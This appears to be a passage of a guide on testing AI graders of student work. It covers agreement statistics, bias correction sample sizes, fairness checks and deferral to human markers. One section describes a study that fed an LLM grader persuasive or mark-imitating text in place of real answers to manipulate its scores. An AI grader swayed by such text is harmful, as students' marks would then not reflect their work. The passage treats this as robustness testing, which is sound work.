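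Anchor scripts catch faults in the set-up. A file may never reach the model, a rubric's deductions may leave a perfect answer with zero, or a ban on partial credit may remove the marks for unfinished work. Any of these faults can ruin a whole class's marks, and a single anchor script can reveal it.

Anchor scripts miss smaller faults. Five scripts are too few to show that a grader is one mark too harsh, and an anchor copied from the answer key can't reveal a mistake in the key. The anchors also test the grader only if they are left out of the prompt, because a grader that sees them as marked examples can just copy the marks.

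### Repeated runs

The next check is to grade the same scripts several times in separate requests and count how many get different grades or move between pass and fail. If the count is high, the teacher can average several runs or choose another model.

Even if none of 30 scripts gets a different mark when graded again, the true rate of change could be as high as about 10%, since a rate of 10% would produce no changes in 30 scripts about 4% of the time. Repeated runs also can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

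### A sample that two people mark

For the main test, two people mark a sample of the class's scripts without seeing each other's marks or the machine's. In American state tests, two people typically score 10% to 20% of written answers, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*. In a class of 200, that would be 20 to 40 scripts.

Every question should appear in the sample, because people can't easily guess which ones a model will grade poorly. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a meta-analysis of 890 results on short-answer scoring, found that how hard a task was for human scorers had no detectable effect on how well models scored it. Models did worst on some of the tasks that people found easiest.

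A purely random sample can also miss rare kinds of script. Corsi and colleagues set aside a fifth of their psychology assignments for choosing prompts and fitting corrections, and by chance that fifth included none of Cambridge's five Third-class assignments. A teacher who has no human marks yet can run the grader first and draw some scripts from each part of the range of marks it gives. If the sample has a larger share of weak scripts than the class does, the teacher should weight the results to match the class's proportions before calculating an average bias.

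Corsi and colleagues' split is worth copying even on a small scale. A teacher who tries several prompts should choose one using part of the sample and measure its accuracy on the rest, since the best prompt may have scored highest by chance.

Having two markers shows how much agreement to expect from a good grader. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives two targets for the QWK between a grader and the average of two human marks:

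$$\text{highest possible} = \sqrt{\rho_2} \qquad \text{as accurate as one marker} = \sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one person's marks, which the correlation between the two markers' marks estimates, and $\rho_2$ is the reliability of the average of their marks. If the markers make errors of the same size, $\rho_2 = 2\rho_1/(1+\rho_1)$.

Suppose the two markers correlate at 0.75. Then $\rho_2$ is 0.86, and against the averaged marks a perfect grader would reach about 0.93, while a grader as accurate as one marker would reach about 0.80. A grader with a QWK of 0.75 against the averaged marks would therefore equal the agreement between the markers but be less accurate than either of them. Averaging removes some of the markers' errors, which makes the average easier to match than a single mark.

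Uto checked the first formula by simulating 1,000 answers marked from 0 to 10. When each marker's errors had a standard deviation of 2 marks, the two markers had a QWK of 0.683 with each other, and a perfect grader had a QWK of 0.890 with their average. The formula predicted 0.901 for the perfect grader.

Both formulas assume that the two markers' errors are independent, which isn't true if they forgive the same mistakes. A third marker from outside the course, grading even ten scripts, would help show whether they do.

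### How much agreement is enough?

The best-known thresholds date from 2012 and come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. All three worked at ETS. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate them:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between machine and human marks | at least 0.70 |
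| Drop from the QWK between two human markers | less than 0.10 |
| Difference between average machine and human marks | less than 0.15 standard deviations |

ETS gives three reasons for 0.70. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so about half the variation in marks comes from what the grader measures and the rest is error. Test makers often require at least 0.70 for the reliability of human raters, and the figure seems to have prevented serious problems in practice. It is a convention, which ETS calls "not immutable".

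A grader has to meet all three thresholds. Grader A from the first section, which always gave one mark too few, passes the first with a QWK of 0.80 but fails the third by a wide margin because its bias is more than 0.6 of a standard deviation. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machine marks that complement human marks on high-stakes tests, so passing them is weaker evidence for a grader that works alone.

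Newer ETS guidance prefers a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the grader with the true score, meaning the average mark that an answer would get from all possible markers. PRMSE is 0 for a grader that does no better than giving everyone the average, and 1 for a perfect one. Double marking makes it possible to estimate the markers' error and subtract it:

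$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E - \sigma^2}{V - \sigma^2}$$

Here $E$ is the average squared difference between the machine mark and one human mark, $V$ is the variance of the human marks, and $\sigma^2$ is the part of that variance due to marker error. If $V$ is 4, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $E$ is 2, the PRMSE is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A second human marker would get the same figure, because each marker's errors have a variance of 1, which makes the average squared difference between their marks 2.

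ETS considers a PRMSE below 0.70 very limited support for a grader. Above 0.95, machine and human marks are interchangeable for most purposes. Between those values, the required value depends on the stakes, on whether the machine mark replaces a human mark or is used alongside it, and on what other evidence supports the grader. ETS also advises stakeholders to agree on the threshold before the analysis, so that nobody chooses one because the grader passes it.

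Casabianca and colleagues show that the accuracy a grader needs depends on how much its marks count. Using data from 11,532 pupils who took a school English test, they added noise to the machine marks for one question until the marks' PRMSE fell from 0.986 to 0.464. When the question carried 4.65% of the total marks, 96.8% of pupils still got the same performance level as they would have with human marking. In a shorter test, where the question carried 8.7%, only 90.0% did. An essay that makes up a student's whole grade needs a far more accurate grader than a question with either of these weights.

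A grader can also do well on some measures and badly on another, so one good figure is not enough to approve it. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a QWK of 0.86, negligible bias and a PRMSE of only 0.25, but don't explain how this happened.

### How many human marks does a bias correction need?

The simplest correction is to add a constant to every mark. The constant comes from the double-marked sample, so it carries the sample's uncertainty with it. If the differences between machine and human marks average $b$ and have a standard deviation of $s$, then with $n$ scripts a 95% interval for the bias is roughly

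$$b \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In an invented example, a grader marks 30 scripts out of 20 and averages 1.2 marks below the human markers, with a spread $s$ of 1.5 marks in the differences. The interval for the grader's bias is about −1.8 to −0.6, allowing a little extra because the spread is itself an estimate. The grader is clearly too harsh, and adding 1.2 to every mark will probably leave a bias of no more than 0.6 in either direction.

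If the bias is only −0.2, the interval excludes zero once $n$ reaches (1.96 × 1.5 / 0.2)², or about 217 scripts. With that many scripts, we would still detect the bias only about half the time, because the observed average will often be closer to zero than the true one. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 440 scripts.

Correcting such a small bias from a small sample can make the marks less accurate. The correction reduces the average squared error only if $n$ is greater than $s^2/b^2$, which is about 56 here. With 30 scripts, the error in the estimated constant would typically be larger than the bias itself, so a teacher whose interval for the bias includes zero is usually better off leaving the marks unchanged.

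Kucia and colleagues calculated how many essays it would take to detect the biases in their three essay collections. They drew 10,000 random samples of five essays, then of ten, and so on, until the 95% interval for the bias no longer included zero. Each collection has two parts, so Llama 3.1 70B has two figures for each mark and prompt:

| Mark | Essays needed, short prompt | Essays needed, full rubric |
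|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 70 and 85 | 10 and 5 |
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 20 and 20 | 515 and 1,460 |
| DREsS, content | 95 and 100 | 340, and not detected in 6,508 |
| DREsS, organisation | 525 and 25 | 155 and 15 |

Needing a large number of essays means there is little bias to find. With the full rubric, Llama had almost no bias on ASAP 2.0. The results also fit the formula. For cohesion with the short prompt, the published figures imply a spread of about 0.57 and a bias of 0.12, which gives about 85 essays.

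Over all the models, marks and prompts, the median number of essays needed to detect a bias was 10 for ASAP 2.0 and 5 for each of the other collections. Kucia and colleagues sensibly recommend correcting bias with a small marked sample before considering further training, but measuring a bias takes more essays than detecting it. Five essays may be enough to show that Llama marks grammar about a point too low, though the estimate could easily be wrong by half a point. Estimating the bias to within 0.2 points would take about 40 essays.

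The last row of the table shows the risk of reusing a correction fitted to other essays. With the same model and short prompt, the bias on organisation was obvious after 25 essays in the older collections but took 525 to detect in essays from undergraduate classes. A constant fitted to the older essays would have overcorrected the classroom ones. Adding a constant also does not change the ranking, and stretching the marks, as Corsi and colleagues tried, can enlarge the errors.

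### Agreement by criterion and by score band

A grader that is too harsh on grammar and too generous on content can still have an overall bias near zero, because the errors cancel out. The teacher should therefore use the same sample to calculate the bias and correlation for each rubric line.

Marks for different criteria may also be too closely correlated, which would suggest that the grader is scoring its general impression under each one (a halo effect). The New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER) checked for this in August 2026, when it reviewed the national qualifications authority's automated marking system. Its *ATS Model Review Report* (2026) compares the correlations between rubric elements in the human marks with those in the machine marks. If the machine's correlations are much higher, its separate marks are a poor basis for feedback. But the comparison won't reveal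 a halo effect that the human markers share.

The teacher should also check each part of the scale separately. Models tend to mark the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low, but the pattern can differ for short answers. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement in the middle of the range, where answers are partly correct and a grader has to decide how much credit an incomplete idea deserves.

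Small samples limit this check. Thirty scripts across five bands give six per band, and if the errors have a spread of 1.5 marks, the bias in each band is uncertain by about 1.2 marks either way. It is better to double-mark extra scripts near the grade boundary that matters most, often the pass mark.

### Gaps between groups of students

The usual check for groups of students compares the average machine mark with the average human mark within each group, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the human marks. ETS reports common limits of 0.10 or 0.15 for the result. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) describes notable differences even in the established e-rater system, for some demographic groups on the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants.

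Few courses have enough students to apply these limits. If human marks on the invented 20-mark assignment have a standard deviation of 3, a limit of 0.10 standard deviations is 0.3 marks. Measuring one group's bias to within 0.3 marks takes about 96 scripts from that group. A department could pool scripts from several courses that use the same grader, or rewrite a few answers in the style of different groups without changing their content.

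This check does not detect unfairness in the human marks. ETS also describes a stricter standard: students of equal ability should get equal machine marks, regardless of group. Testing this requires estimating each answer's true score, because two answers with the same human mark may not be equally good.

Test companies may leave detailed study of rater variation and subgroups until late. LANGUAGECERT, which runs English tests, first compared its automated writing marks with those of trained markers on a large scale and left that study for later stages. This order is reasonable, but a grader that has passed only the first stage has not yet passed a test of fairness.

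### Reworded and off-topic answers

A grader should give an answer the same mark if its wording changes but its meaning does not. Deng and colleagues altered students' science answers with software and had Qwen 2.5-72B grade them again. Paraphrasing, added hyphens and odd characters made almost no difference. Typing errors, filler words and scanning errors lowered accuracy, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most.

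Some of that damage may come from the rewording software rather than the grader. In the two wrongly rejected answers that Deng and colleagues examined, the new word had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the grader may have been right to reject them. In science, replacing a technical term with an everyday synonym often changes the claim. A teacher who tries this test should read each altered answer first, and a few good rewordings will be more informative than many automatic ones.

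Deng and colleagues also tried to sway the grader by replacing real answers with replies that had no content, text meant to persuade it, or text that imitated the format of a mark. The grader rejected over 90% of the replies in every category. In most of the remaining cases, it either saw a correct answer in an almost empty reply, apparently by borrowing from the reference answer, or treated a claim about quality as the student's own comment and gave partial credit.

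The test replaced the whole answer with this text, so it doesn't show what happens when a student adds such text to a real but weak answer. A person should look at any submission that addresses the grader instead of answering the question.

The teacher should also submit a good answer to a different question. The grader should give it few or no marks, but one that rewards fluent writing may give it more. These checks show whether a mark is stable and whether it depends on the question, but not whether the original mark was right.

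### Sending unsure cases to a person

A grader that fails on some answers may still be useful if those answers can be identified and marked by a person instead. Deng and colleagues graded each answer ten times and accepted the most common label only if enough runs agreed. Otherwise, a person marked the answer. They raised the required share of runs from 55% to 95%, or from six of the ten runs to all ten. Coverage is the share of answers that the machine still graded.

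| | Two labels, loosest rule | Two labels, strictest rule | Five labels, loosest rule | Five labels, strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.2% | 85.6% | 92.8% | 54% |
| Accuracy on graded answers | 77.4% | 81.1% | 59.3% | 64.1% |
| Wrong labels per 1,000 answers | 222 | 162 | 378 | 194 |
| Answers per 1,000 sent to a person | 18 | 144 | 72 | 460 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. With two labels, the strictest rule sent people 126 more answers per 1,000, about 60 of which the machine had labelled wrongly. With five labels, it sent 388 more, about 184 of which were wrong. In both cases, roughly half of the extra answers people check would be ones the machine had labelled correctly.

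The 162 remaining wrong labels are the bigger problem. All ten runs agreed on them, so no stricter version of the rule could have caught them. The runs share the same model, prompt and answer key, so if the model misunderstands a criterion, it will probably do so in all ten. On the psychology assignments, Claude Opus 4.6's runs almost always agreed with each other but usually disagreed with the human markers.

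Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, but models tend to make the same errors, as the three models tested at the British universities did. In that study, Corsi and colleagues also collected a confidence rating from the models with every mark, but left the ratings out of their analysis because they were uninformative.

Comparing the machine's mark with a person's is a better way to decide whether the machine's mark should count. For the TOEFL, *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) recommended counting the machine's mark only if it was within 1.5 points of a human mark on one writing task and within 1.0 point on the other. A person must still mark every essay, so the machine replaces only the second marker.

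A grader's bias should be corrected before its marks are used to decide which scripts need another human mark. Suppose a course asks for another human mark whenever machine and human differ by more than 3 marks, and the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 marks. An unbiased grader would trigger the rule on about 5 scripts in 100. A grader that marked 1.2 marks too low on average would trigger it on about 12, and the human mark would be fine on nearly all of the extra scripts. ETS warns that a poorly matched machine mark is an inefficient check, since it flags good human marks and misses bad ones.

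### What education authorities allow

In England, a model can't be the only marker for regulated qualifications. The regulator, Ofqual, defines an assessor as a person who judges a learner's attainment. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that a machine working alone does not meet this definition. Gateway applies the rule to all the qualifications it awards, including assessments that schools and colleges mark themselves. Ofqual does not regulate university degrees.

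The rule allows a model to mark alongside a person. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper on high-stakes qualifications, considers several ways of using AI in marking and stresses validity, transparency, fairness and accountability. Double marking like the TOEFL's would keep a person's judgement in every mark.

Texas gives the machine a larger role in its state school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* describes a system in which an automated engine scores written answers and human scorers take those with low confidence values. Like Deng and colleagues' deferral rule, this system depends on how well the confidence value identifies wrong marks. A state can measure that by having people also score some of the high-confidence answers.

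New Zealand has reviewed its machine-marking system twice in 2026. The February edition of NZCER's *ATS Model Review Report* (2026) covers whether the system is ready for operational use, outliers, differences between groups and whether the system could be used for other assessments. The August edition compares machine and human marks again on later tests, with separate results by task, rubric element and demographic group. A university could similarly double-mark a fresh sample each term and whenever the supplier changes the model.
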